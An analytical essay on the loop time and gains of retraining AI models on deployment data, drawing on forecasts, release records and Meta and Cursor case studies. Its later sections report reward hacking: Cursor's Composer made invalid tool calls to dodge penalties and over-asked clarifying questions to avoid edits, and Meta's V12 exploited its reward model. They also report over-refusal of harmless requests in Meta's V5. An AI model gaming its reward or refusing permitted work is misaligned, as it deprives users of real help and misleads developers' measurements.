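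If a model can learn mainly from data produced inside the company, its developer can update it very often. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that does this. In January 2027, OpenBrain updates the weights of its model Agent-2 every day, training it on data that the previous day's version generated. OpenBrain also pays people to record themselves doing long tasks, and trains the model by reinforcement learning on games, coding and research problems. Agent-2 triples the speed of the company's research on algorithms.

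None of these sources is feedback from customers. The interval between versions is one day, but the loop time could be much longer. Each daily update is also limited to lessons that were available the day before.

*Takeoff Forecast*, the supplement in which Kokotajlo and Lifland explain the scenario's later pace, likewise treats retraining as quick. They write that developers can apply better algorithms "almost immediately" to train better AIs, whereas new chips take a long time to manufacture. For each step in capability, they estimate how long human researchers would need and then how much AI would speed up the work. If the time estimated for human researchers includes training runs, this method assumes that AI speeds those up along with the rest of the work.

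For the last stage of their forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that human researchers would need 95 years to get from an AI far better than any human at AI research to one far better at every cognitive task. With AI doing the research, their median estimate is about two months. That is shorter than the 100-day training run at the start of Davidson's spreadsheet, so the forecast requires either much faster training or continual updates to an existing model.

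A later revision made the median forecast slower, for reasons unrelated to retraining. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts more weight on research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. In the older model, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed took about 30% less time than the previous one. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 20% longer if better research taste were the only source of improvement, although doublings still get faster in 38% of simulations. The model assumes that data progress keeps pace with algorithmic progress. Lifland added about a year and a half to the model's median date, partly because data might be harder to obtain than the model assumes. About three months later, AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved up from late 2029 to mid-2028.

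In the December 2025 revision, Kokotajlo also suggests that learning from all of a company's deployed agents might make up for how much data today's models need, and that regular weight updates might make up for their lack of continual learning. Learning from all the agents would certainly provide more data. A million agents working at once accumulate a year of working time in about half a minute, but half a minute is too short to observe a consequence that takes a week to appear.

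### Data a developer cannot make for itself

A developer's need for real-world feedback depends partly on what it wants the model to learn. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes automating AI research from automating other work. In AI research, the developer can watch its models fail at their actual job and design training tasks to correct those failures. It can also reuse the same training data in many experiments, so searching for algorithms faster does not require proportionally more data.

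Two problems would still slow research down. First, developers have so far improved their data largely by drawing on human expertise, for example by paying specialists to demonstrate their work. Once models surpass the specialists, the models must produce better examples themselves, which takes time and computing power. Second, models would have too little material to learn new techniques from. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the standard design for language models, from an enormous number of tutorials, discussions and programs. When an AI invents a replacement, no such material exists, and a handful of AI-written papers would not be enough for models that need many examples.

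Forethought argues that these problems would make each step of an explosion harder by about the same proportion. If three steps would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months, making each 50% longer gives 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so the explosion takes longer but still accelerates. Overall, Forethought estimates that data problems would probably not double the explosion's length.

The same paper describes a greater threat, which it classes as a shortage of computing power. Some algorithms bring large benefits only when developers train bigger models on more data. If half of past progress depended on such scaling, an explosion on a fixed supply of computers would lose that half. In Davidson and Houlden's model, progress accelerates only if each doubling of research effort produces more than one doubling of software. Halving their median of 1.2 doublings gives 0.6, so progress would slow down.

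For other kinds of work, the developer needs data from outside. Forethought proposes that 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would give the AI more than 300 years of experience in that job. This would be enough only if models could learn from about as few examples as people do. Forethought expects AI researchers to invent methods that make this possible, and points out that learning methods often transfer between subjects even when trained models do not. For instance, AlphaZero's method can train a network to master either chess or Go, although a network trained on chess cannot play Go.

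The recordings would be weaker evidence than their length suggests. They would not be on-policy, because they would show what people did but not what happens when a model makes its own mistakes. Four months of recording also cannot show how a two-year project turned out, however many people take part. Either gap would bring back the need for deployment and the wait that comes with it.

Access to data is another problem, because many companies regard their internal data as their main advantage and do not want an AI developer to pass its lessons on to competitors. Forethought suggests that developers could pay for the data with their own shares, or train a separate model for each company under an exclusive agreement. Exclusive agreements would slow learning, because the lessons from one company would not reach the others. Forethought nevertheless guesses that AI would learn to do most work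 in competitive industries within a year of an explosion.

### How much each round loses

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that self-improvement will keep accelerating. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), Lambert accepts that AI models are becoming central to developing new ones, but expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. Lambert's earlier *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025) also discusses factors that would slow an intelligence explosion.

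One reason for these doubts is that AI agents are best at improving a single measure, such as a model's prediction error on a fixed test, and a better score often does not make the model more useful. According to Lambert, more than 90% of the difficulty of good post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, where a developer must improve some abilities without damaging others. This is a problem for a fast internal loop because the developer may need users to find out whether a higher test score reflects a more useful model.

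Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. A researcher can gain a lot by directing three or four, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40 every day, and hardly anyone for 300. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar ideas. Finally, experiments at the largest scale cost so much that company leaders will keep deciding who gets computing power, which Lambert considers a small but permanent source of friction.

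These frictions mostly reduce the gain per loop and leave the loop time unchanged. Their effect depends on whether they grow. If each loop would improve a model by 10% but friction removes 30% of that gain, the model improves by 7% per loop and growth is still exponential. For growth to become linear, the gains must shrink from 10% to 9.1%, then 8.3%, and so on. Lambert argues that more computing power and more agents bring more waste and repetition, which would make the gains shrink. Forethought's argument about data instead requires the friction to stay about the same from one loop to the next.

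Lambert gives no figure for the loss per round and does not discuss retraining time. Forethought's claim that the handicap stays constant is also a judgement, not a measurement. To distinguish between these two views, a developer would have to measure the gain from several successive rounds on the same scale and with computing power held fixed, since added computing power could hide a rising loss.

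## What release and training records show

Developers publish their models' release dates and often the dates when the training data ends. Researchers have also estimated how long training runs last. Each of these figures helps narrow down the loop time, though none measures it directly.

### How long a model keeps the lead

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. No later model has led for even 100 days. By the end of June 2026 the lead had changed 17 times, and the median lead since GPT-4 lasted about seven weeks.

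The seven-week figure measures the time until any company releases a better model, so it depends on the number of companies as well as their speed. Suppose three developers each need six months to produce a better model, and their releases are evenly spaced, so the lead changes every two months. If a fourth developer joins at the same pace, the lead changes every six or seven weeks, although nobody is learning from users any faster. A new leader from a rival company also hasn't had access to the old leader's user records. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* attributes the shorter leads to fiercer competition, with faster but smaller jumps in capability.

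Some changes of leader happen within one company. By Epoch's dates, GPT-5 took the lead from o3-pro in August 2025 and lost it 61 days later to GPT-5 Pro, and all three are OpenAI models. GPT-5 Pro scored 150.5 and GPT-5 scored 150.0, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, and notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. A small difference can also hide a change of leader. Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June 2026, just below GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3, so Epoch never counted it as the leader, although each score's uncertainty range is more than ten points wide.

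GPT-4's long lead does not show that OpenAI's loop from deployment to retraining took a year, because an update can make a model more useful to its users without raising its benchmark scores.

### How often each company releases a model

A company's own release dates are more informative, because the company can train each model on records of how people used its previous ones. The next table lists major releases by three companies, but omits most smaller models and some larger ones, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Dates up to June 2026 are from Epoch's data, and later ones are from company announcements and news reports.

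| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug–Sept 2025 | GPT-5 (7 Aug) | Claude Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sept) | – |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | GPT-5.1 (13 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | Claude Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov), Gemini 3 Flash (17 Dec) |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (5 Feb), GPT-5.4 (5 Mar) | Claude Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (17 Feb) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb) |
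| Apr–June 2026 | GPT-5.5 (23 Apr) | Claude Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May), Claude Fable 5 (9 June) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (19 May) |
| July–Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (3 Sept) | Claude Fable 5.1 (1 Sept) | Gemini 3.6 Flash (21 July) |
| Oct–Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (17 Nov) | Claude Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | Gemini 4 Carbon (28 Oct), Gemini 4 Neon (18 Nov) |

A new version in a line of models typically follows the previous one after about ten weeks. Anthropic released Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 at intervals of 10, 10 and 6 weeks, and its three Fable models at intervals of 12 and 10 weeks. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra after 75 days, or just under 11 weeks.

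Google's release interval was shorter still in the autumn of 2026. 杨 (2026), in *奇袭GPT-6.2！谷歌迄今最强Gemini登场，7周内第四发，RSI时代真来了*, counts Neon as the company's fourth Gemini 4 model in seven weeks. The headline links this pace to the arrival of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. But the models are partly a product range. AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026) places Neon between the faster Hydrogen and the more powerful Carbon. A company can train several such models at the same time and release them one after another.

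The dates also make it unlikely that Neon learned from the public's use of Carbon. Google announced Carbon on 28 October but didn't open it to developers, businesses and consumers until 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Neon followed eight days later. A one-week A/B test like Meta's would have left one day for collecting feedback, training and safety review.

The date a model is announced is therefore a poor guide to when people start using it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that some organizations had access to GPT-6 Astra days before ChatGPT's paying customers. OpenAI had already slowed the release to add safety testing. A company's own staff may start much earlier. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes engineers using the new model for large software migrations before its release.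 Their experience could enter the next round of training before any customer had used the model.

Counting names can also overstate the number of models. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to everyone and offers Mythos 5.2 to approved organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research, but both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 also had Mythos counterparts, so these six names refer to three models.

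### Several releases from one base model

A new version of a model can use the same base model as the previous version. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 start from the same checkpoint, Kimi K2.5. The Chinese company Moonshot released that checkpoint with open weights in January 2026, so its original training did not use Cursor's user records.

Much of what Cursor added for version 2.5 did not come from users either. Cursor trained it on 25 times as many synthetic (software-generated) tasks as it used for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it. The program's tests show whether the model succeeded.

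Cursor also found a way to correct single mistakes in long jobs. If the model tries to use a tool that does not exist, software inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point and records how the model's choice changes. Training then moves the model towards making the better choice without the reminder. This works on mistakes that would hardly affect the score for the whole job, and no customer has to notice them. The improvement from Composer 2 to 2.5 is therefore a poor measure of what the model learned from its users.

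Cursor is meanwhile training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much computation. It therefore releases changes on three schedules: small updates as often as every five hours, occasional numbered versions on an existing base, and, much more rarely, a new base. Each schedule has its own loop time. A change based on feedback about how Composer handles an instruction might reach users the same day, but an improvement that requires a larger model has to wait for the new base.

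### From the end of the training data to release

Larger developers rarely state which releases share a base, but the dates of their training data offer some clues. Anthropic's support pages list January 2026 as the training data date for three of its models, and OpenAI's summary for the EU dates the end of GPT-6 Astra's web crawl to about May 2026. Two software directory listings, TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), give dates for the newest models. Where a source gives only a month, the table counts from the end of that month, so the true lag could be about four weeks longer.

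| Model | Training data ends | Release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | 16 April 2026 | 11 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 28 May 2026 | 17 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 18 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 19 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | About May 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 14 weeks |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 May 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 26 weeks |

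The lag for GPT-6.2 Astra is nearly twice that for GPT-6 Astra, but the two models' data ends at about the same time, as one would expect if OpenAI gave the same base more post-training. Each further release from an old base has a longer lag, however quickly the developer works, so the difference does not mean that OpenAI's process slowed down. A shared cutoff date only suggests a shared base, though. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 also have the same cutoff date, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts Fable 5 in a separate and more capable class of model.

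The lag can overstate the age of user data, because developers add material in post-training after the main collection of text has ended. GPT-6 Astra's training data, for instance, includes material from as late as August. It can also understate that age, because the lag is based on the newest material and a training set may include conversations that are years old.

If GPT-6.2 Astra learned from the public's use of GPT-6 Astra, the loop time for that data would have been at most 75 days, the time between the two releases. In that time, OpenAI would have had to collect the data, train on it, test the new model and release it. The May cutoff does not rule this out, because it may not apply to feedback used in post-training.

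OpenAI was still changing the model shortly before its release. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports early testers' complaints that the model got stuck in unproductive loops and stopped work too soon. OpenAI replied that some of them had missed last-minute improvements. If those improvements came from retraining, some of the experience used to train the final version could have been only weeks or days old.

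### How long training runs last

The training run is likely to be one of the longest stages in producing a new base model. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how training times had changed, using 38 large language models that were among the five largest by computation when they were released. It found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. At that rate, runs double in length roughly every two years. Longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018.

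Epoch expected this growth to end at a run length of about nine months, because a developer that trains for longer loses to one that starts later with better chips and algorithms. The argument comes from Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. Suppose that a developer has a fixed budget and must finish at time T. If it starts at time S, it trains for T − S years with the technology of time S. If technology improves at a rate g, the useful computation it gets is proportional to

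e^(gS) × (T − S)

Starting later raises the first factor and lowers the second. The derivative with respect to S is e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1], which is zero when

T − S = 1/g

The best length is therefore the inverse of the rate of progress. Epoch estimates that each year algorithms become 3 times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation. The rate of progress is then g = ln(3) + ln(1.35) = 1.40 a year, so the best run lasts 1/1.40 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

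With the same rates, the next table compares runs that all end on 31 December.

| Start | Length of run | Efficiency compared with January | Useful computation (12-month run = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 12 months | 1.0 times | 100 |
| Mid-April | 8.6 months | 1.5 times | 107 |
| 1 July | 6 months | 2.0 times | 101 |
| 1 October | 3 months | 2.9 times | 71 |

The exact length of a training run makes little difference near the best length. A six-month run achieves 94% of the maximum useful computation, so a developer that wants to include more recent user data can shorten its run by more than two months and lose little. Cutting the run to three months loses about a third of the useful computation.

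The estimate is sensitive to the speed of algorithmic progress, which Sevilla and colleagues consider the greatest uncertainty. Epoch estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. With a factor of 2, the best training run lasts about 12 months, and with a factor of 6, it lasts less than six months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast as Epoch estimates, the best run would last about a month, compared with the 100 days at the start of Davidson's spreadsheet.

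Growing budgets are another reason to start a training run later. In a calculation they corrected in 2023, Sevilla and colleagues found that the best length for a training run is 6.5 months if hardware and algorithms improve, budgets grow, and the developer cannot add chips during the run. Epoch left budgets out of its 2025 estimate because developers can add chips during a run. But growing budgets still mattered in a calculation that Sevilla and colleagues published in May 2026 for a developer that can add chips but cannot change its algorithms during a run. The best length was 10.2 months, compared with 1.2 years when they ignored budget growth. That calculation uses their older, lower estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. With Epoch's newer rates for algorithms and hardware and the 2022 rate for budgets, the same equation gives about 6.6 months.

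Epoch's trend would reach its nine-month limit in about May 2027, although the confidence interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. If 6.6 months is the better estimate, the trend would already have reached the limit in the summer of 2026. The limit applies only to the length of one training run, while the whole loop also includes collecting feedback, testing and release. It also assumes that developers buy their chips, since those that rent have reason to wait and then train briefly on a larger number.

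GPT-6 Astra does not fit the trend very well. The trend implies that the largest runs lasted about seven months by September 2026, but OpenAI released the model about 14 weeks after its web crawl ended. Either the run was much shorter than that or OpenAI added newer text after the run had started. Epoch's estimate is an average for the largest models, so it may not apply to any particular one.

A developer can release a new model every ten weeks even if training runs are long. Training a new base model for each release would require about three seven-month runs at once, each with its own computers. Reusing a base model for several releases is cheaper, and the training-data dates are consistent with developers doing so.

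### How much user data each version contains

Public release dates, training-data dates and run lengths are not enough to tell whether a developer has a deployment loop. They could be identical for a developer that trained every version on last month's conversations and one that never used conversations.

Benchmark gains do not show how much of a model's improvement came from deployment. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. That is the total improvement over 75 days. Some of it may come from what people did with GPT-6 Astra, but synthetic tasks, better algorithms and additional training could have produced all of it.

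The EU's summaries come closest to filling this gap, but a developer only has to state in them whether it used data from its users. To calculate a loop time, an outsider would also need to know when the conversations took place and how many were used to train each version. The outsider still wouldn't know the gain per loop, because a large amount of user data may improve a model very little. A developer could measure the gain by training two copies of the same checkpoint with the same amount of computation, one with the latest user data and one without. The difference between them in an A/B test would be the gain from that round of user data.

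## Two products that retrain on their users

Nie and colleagues at Meta ran an experiment close to that one. They used reinforcement learning to train two copies of the same checkpoint of the chat model behind Meta's AI characters. One copy was trained on prompts from users' conversations with the latest model, and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, people who got the first copy used the characters 10.6% more on one measure and 1.6% more on another. The test compared new data with old data rather than with no data, and the researchers do not give the age of the old prompts. Still, the result is direct evidence that recent usage data can be more useful than older data.

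The best-documented cases of language models that learn repeatedly from their users are CharacterFlywheel, Meta's series of 15 character models, and the two loops Cursor has described for its coding models, Tab and Composer. Each round took Meta about a month, while Cursor's rounds took between an hour and a half and five hours.

### The stages of each loop

Tab predicts what a programmer will do next and suggests it, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, which Cursor published in September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how users' choices train Tab. Composer is an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. The description of its retraining loop dates from March 2026.

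| Stage | Meta's character models | Cursor Tab | Cursor Composer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | People chat with AI characters | Programmers accept or ignore suggestions | Programmers respond to an agent's work |
| Training signal | Annotators' preferences, through a reward model | Acceptances and rejections | Signals that software derives from users' responses |
| Training | Starts again from Llama 3.1 with an updated dataset | Adjusts the current weights | Adjusts the current weights |
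| Checks before release | Benchmarks, human comparisons, red-teaming, one-week A/B test | Not stated | Automated tests for lost abilities |
| Time per round | 19 to 41 days after launch | 1.5 to 2 hours | About 5 hours |

Meta's rounds became longer over time. The seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 came out an average of 22 days apart, and the eight after it came out an average of 31 days apart. The last three intervals were each about 40 days.

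Those are the intervals between releases. Meta does not state the loop time, but it can be roughly estimated from the dates of Meta's preference labels. Four batches of labels are dated 23 September, 18 October, 18 November and 29 December 2024, each a week before a listed release. If Meta used each batch for the next release, it had only a week to train and check the model. Meta more probably used each batch for the release after that, which would mean 32 to 48 days between the date of a batch and the release trained on it.

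Cursor runs its training rounds one after another, so its loop time is nearly the same as its release interval. In each round for Composer, software in the editor converts users' responses into reward signals, using billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from conversations with the current checkpoint. Cursor then adjusts the weights and tests the new checkpoint before deploying it. The tests include CursorBench, the company's own software engineering benchmark. The five hours cover the whole round, including data collection.

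Tab's training signal is simpler. In an example that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training pushes Tab to show a suggestion only when p is above that threshold. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether Tab can jump to another part of the code.

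### Why both companies want fresh data

Tab's training method, called policy gradient, uses the model's actions and the rewards that followed to estimate how a small change in the weights would change the average reward. The estimate is correct only if the model being trained produced those actions, which is why the method needs on-policy data. After one update, the old suggestions come from a slightly different model, so Cursor must deploy the new one and collect data again. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so even a round of 1.5 to 2 hours covers about 25 to 33 million of them.

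Composer needs large batches because each user's request gets only one attempt. In simulated training, a developer can have the model try the same task 16 or 128 times and reinforce what the best attempts had in common, as Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the computing company Fireworks explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. When a real programmer is unhappy with a single attempt, it is unclear whether the model did badly or the task was too hard.

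Averaging over many users removes this noise, but slowly. Suppose one way of making an edit satisfies 50% of users and a better way satisfies 51%. A standard statistical test needs about 39,000 attempts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Halving the difference quadruples the number of attempts needed. Older conversations would provide more data, but Jackson and colleagues warn that off-policy training makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

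Waiting for fresh data also wastes computing power. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2 at Cursor, told Sequoia Capital that each live update has to be very large and that the processors sit idle for a long time between updates. Simulated training can keep them busy by starting new attempts before the old ones finish, though this makes the data slightly outdated. Simulated updates take 5 to 15 minutes each, so 20 to 60 of them fit in the time of one live round.

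Meta's preference labels also lose value quickly. The reward model that Meta trained on data up to 23 September 2024 predicted annotators' choices with 72.5% accuracy on that month's batch and 57.2% on October's, compared with 50% for guessing. The October and November reward models also did worse on the batches that followed them, falling from 72.1% to 55.7% and from 72.5% to 61.9%. Accuracy was lower when annotators had chatted with the characters themselves instead of reading logged conversations. On those labels, the September model's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, no better than guessing.

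The September model's accuracy then levelled off, at 55.8% on the November batch and 57.5% on the December batch, about the same as on October's. If the model had been ageing gradually, its accuracy would have kept falling, so the batches probably differed in ways that a reward model could learn only by training on them. New labels corrected the drop without reducing accuracy on earlier batches. Meta therefore had to wait for annotators in every round, and could not have run several rounds on one set of labels without losing much of the reward model's accuracy.

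A developer can shorten that wait by having only one person judge each pair of replies. Nie and colleagues compared reward models trained on pairs labeled by one annotator with models trained on pairs where three annotators agreed. Both were right about 71% of the time on test pairs where the annotators were unanimous. They caution that tasks with factual answers may need stricter agreement.

### What the A/B tests found

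Meta has two measures of how much people use the characters. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in the test week in which a user was active. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity among people who were active at least once. The next table compares each of the eight versions after launch with the model then in service. It gives the change in both measures, with approximate 95% margins of error.

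| Version | Release | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 19 August 2024 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 |
| V9 | 11 September | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 |
| V10 | 30 September | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 |
| V11 | 25 October | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 |
| V12 | 25 November | +0.05% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 |
| V13 | 5 January 2025 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 |
| V14 | 14 February | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 |
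| V15 | 25 March | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements in both breadth and depth. Their figures show that seven improved each measure but only six improved both, because V8 lost a little breadth. That loss is well within the margin of error. Four versions (V10, V11, V13 and V14) improved both measures by more than the margin.

Cursor gives totals instead of results for each round. The version of Tab trained on users' choices made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If programmers had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new one would have made 79 suggestions, and they would have accepted about 25. Rejected suggestions, which distract programmers, would have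 fallen from 75 to 54.

In the A/B test for Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and don't say how many rounds of training produced these changes.

Cursor could hardly have run such a test for every checkpoint. A week contains about 34 five-hour rounds, so about 33 newer versions would come out before a one-week test of any version ended. If the week's improvement were spread evenly over those rounds, detecting one round's share would also take more than 1,100 times as many users as detecting the whole week's improvement. A developer with a very short retraining loop can therefore make progress that it can measure only over many rounds combined.

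### When the model exploited its reward

V12 was Meta's clearest failure. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model rated V12's reply above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, one of the best scores in the series. On prompts from internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7%, and real users became slightly less engaged. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed V12 towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably. They decided that future versions should win less than 65% of these comparisons, and ideally about 60%.

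The limit is uncertain. V14 won 68.1% of comparisons on user traffic, above the limit, and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. V11 won 66.5% and also did very well. Unlike V12, both won more than half of the comparisons on internal conversations, so a disagreement between the two scores may be a better warning than a high score on user traffic. Meta has only one failed version to go on, which is too few to tell which warning is better.

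Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so those examples could not earn a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as bad.

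The second was harder to recognize because asking clarifying questions is often helpful. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask a question when an edit looked risky. Nothing in the reward discouraged further questions, and the share of responses containing edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the behaviour.

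Tab's reward creates almost the same incentive, since showing nothing earns 0 and a bad suggestion earns less. Cursor wanted Tab to hold back in this way. A programmer who is typing loses little when Tab offers no suggestion. But this kind of reward can damage Composer, because a programmer who has asked it to fix a bug wants the bug fixed.

Meta found the opposite problem with clarifying questions. Its users often saved their thumbs-up for the final answer rather than giving it to an early question, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, where flattery and thanks are common. After V12, Meta used predictions of user behaviour only to help choose examples of good replies, not as a direct reward.

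Some faults can pass from one version of a model to the next through the conversations used in training. In one of Meta's experiments, researchers removed all emojis from the text that the reward model saw, so it could not reward them. The chat model's average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because it imitated the earlier turns in each conversation, where a previous version had written the character's replies. Meta now removes such habits from the prompts before training.

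Loop time also affects how long a fault lasts. In internal tests, V5 refused 29% of harmless requests, up from 17%. The rate did not return to its earlier level until V10, 15 weeks later, although Nie and colleagues describe the process as self-correcting. Cursor can release a correction the same day once it understands the problem. But if nobody notices a fault, a week of five-hour rounds can reinforce it 34 times.

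### What happened to other abilities

Higher engagement did not make Meta's model more capable in general. V7, the last version before the public launch, scored lower in mathematics and programming than the general-purpose Llama model it started from. The next table also includes V14, the last version for which Meta gives these scores.

| Test | Llama 70B | V7 | V14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.0% | 50.5% | 58.7% |
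| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.1% | 92.3% | 93.6% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 86.0% | 66.6% | 55.8% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 80.5% | 77.4% | 76.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 46.7% | 39.3% | 44.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.6% | 79.5% | 84.5% |

V7's losses came from tuning the model for conversation with the help of testers and annotators. Large-scale public traffic cannot have caused them, because it began only after V7's release. After seven more months of rounds, V14 had recovered part of the loss in mathematics and slightly overtaken Llama in general knowledge, but its score on one programming test had fallen by another 11 points.

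Meta was trying only to keep these scores from falling. They matter here because engagement grew rapidly between July 2024 and February 2025, while the model's score on MBPP, a programming benchmark, fell steadily for most of that time.

Following a character's instructions is closer to what people usually mean by an ability, and the loop did help with it. The proportion of replies that broke the instructions fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8. Most of that improvement also came before the launch, when Meta relied on testers and paid annotators. The annotators marked replies that violated a character's description and rewrote them, which provided far more precise information than a user ending a conversation does.

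### If the gains compounded

Multiplying the eight results after launch gives a total increase of 21% in breadth and 74% in depth. If the errors in the separate tests are independent, the error ranges are roughly 17% to 25% for breadth and 60% to 90% for depth. Dividing the increase evenly over the eight rounds and applying the earlier growth formula gives a yearly rate.

| Measure | Increase over eight rounds | Average gain per loop | Growth in a year |
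|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement breadth | 21% | 2.4% | 1.3 times |
| Engagement depth | 74% | 7.2% | 2.3 times |

Cursor does not say how long Composer took to achieve the 2.28% rise in edits kept, and the yearly rate depends almost entirely on that time. The next table shows the rate for different assumed times.

| Assumed time for the 2.28% gain | Five-hour rounds | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
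| 5 hours | 1 | about 10^17 times |
| 1 week | 34 | 3.2 times |
| 1 month | 146 | 1.3 times |
| 3 months | 438 | 1.1 times |

The first row is impossible because users cannot keep more than 100% of edits, and the other rows reach the same limit later. Calculating the gain per loop requires both the 2.28% total and the number of rounds that produced it, so neither the total nor the five-hour interval is enough.

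### Why these are not growth rates for capability

Meta's calculation has a known number of rounds, but it assumes each week's gain lasted. People may talk to a character more in the first days simply because its replies are different. If half of every change in depth faded after the test, the total over eight rounds would be 33% instead of 74%. A developer could check this by keeping a small group of users on V7 for eight months and then comparing them with users of V15. Nie and colleagues report no such comparison. They show engagement rising throughout the period, but say model updates were not the only cause.

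Before the launch, Meta compared its models with a fixed opponent, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Annotators preferred V2's replies to GPT-4o's 38.5% of the time and V7's 46.2% of the time. They also preferred each version to the one before it, but only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, adding up the five small gains from V3 to V7 predicts that V7 would win about 45% of comparisons with GPT-4o. This is close to the actual result, so the small gains did accumulate on this measure. Meta gives no figures of this kind for the versions after launch.

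Part of the later growth came from changes that did not require another round of user feedback, including new features. V9 first let users ask a character for a picture, and Meta found that this raised breadth by 1.7%, which is V9's entire gain. V10 let characters send pictures without being asked, which Nie and colleagues call the main cause of its 2.1% gain. Without those two versions, the total increase in breadth is 16% instead of 21%. Meta also changed its reinforcement learning method, which produced a 1.5% gain in a separate test, and used a much larger, unreleased model to write some of the training examples.

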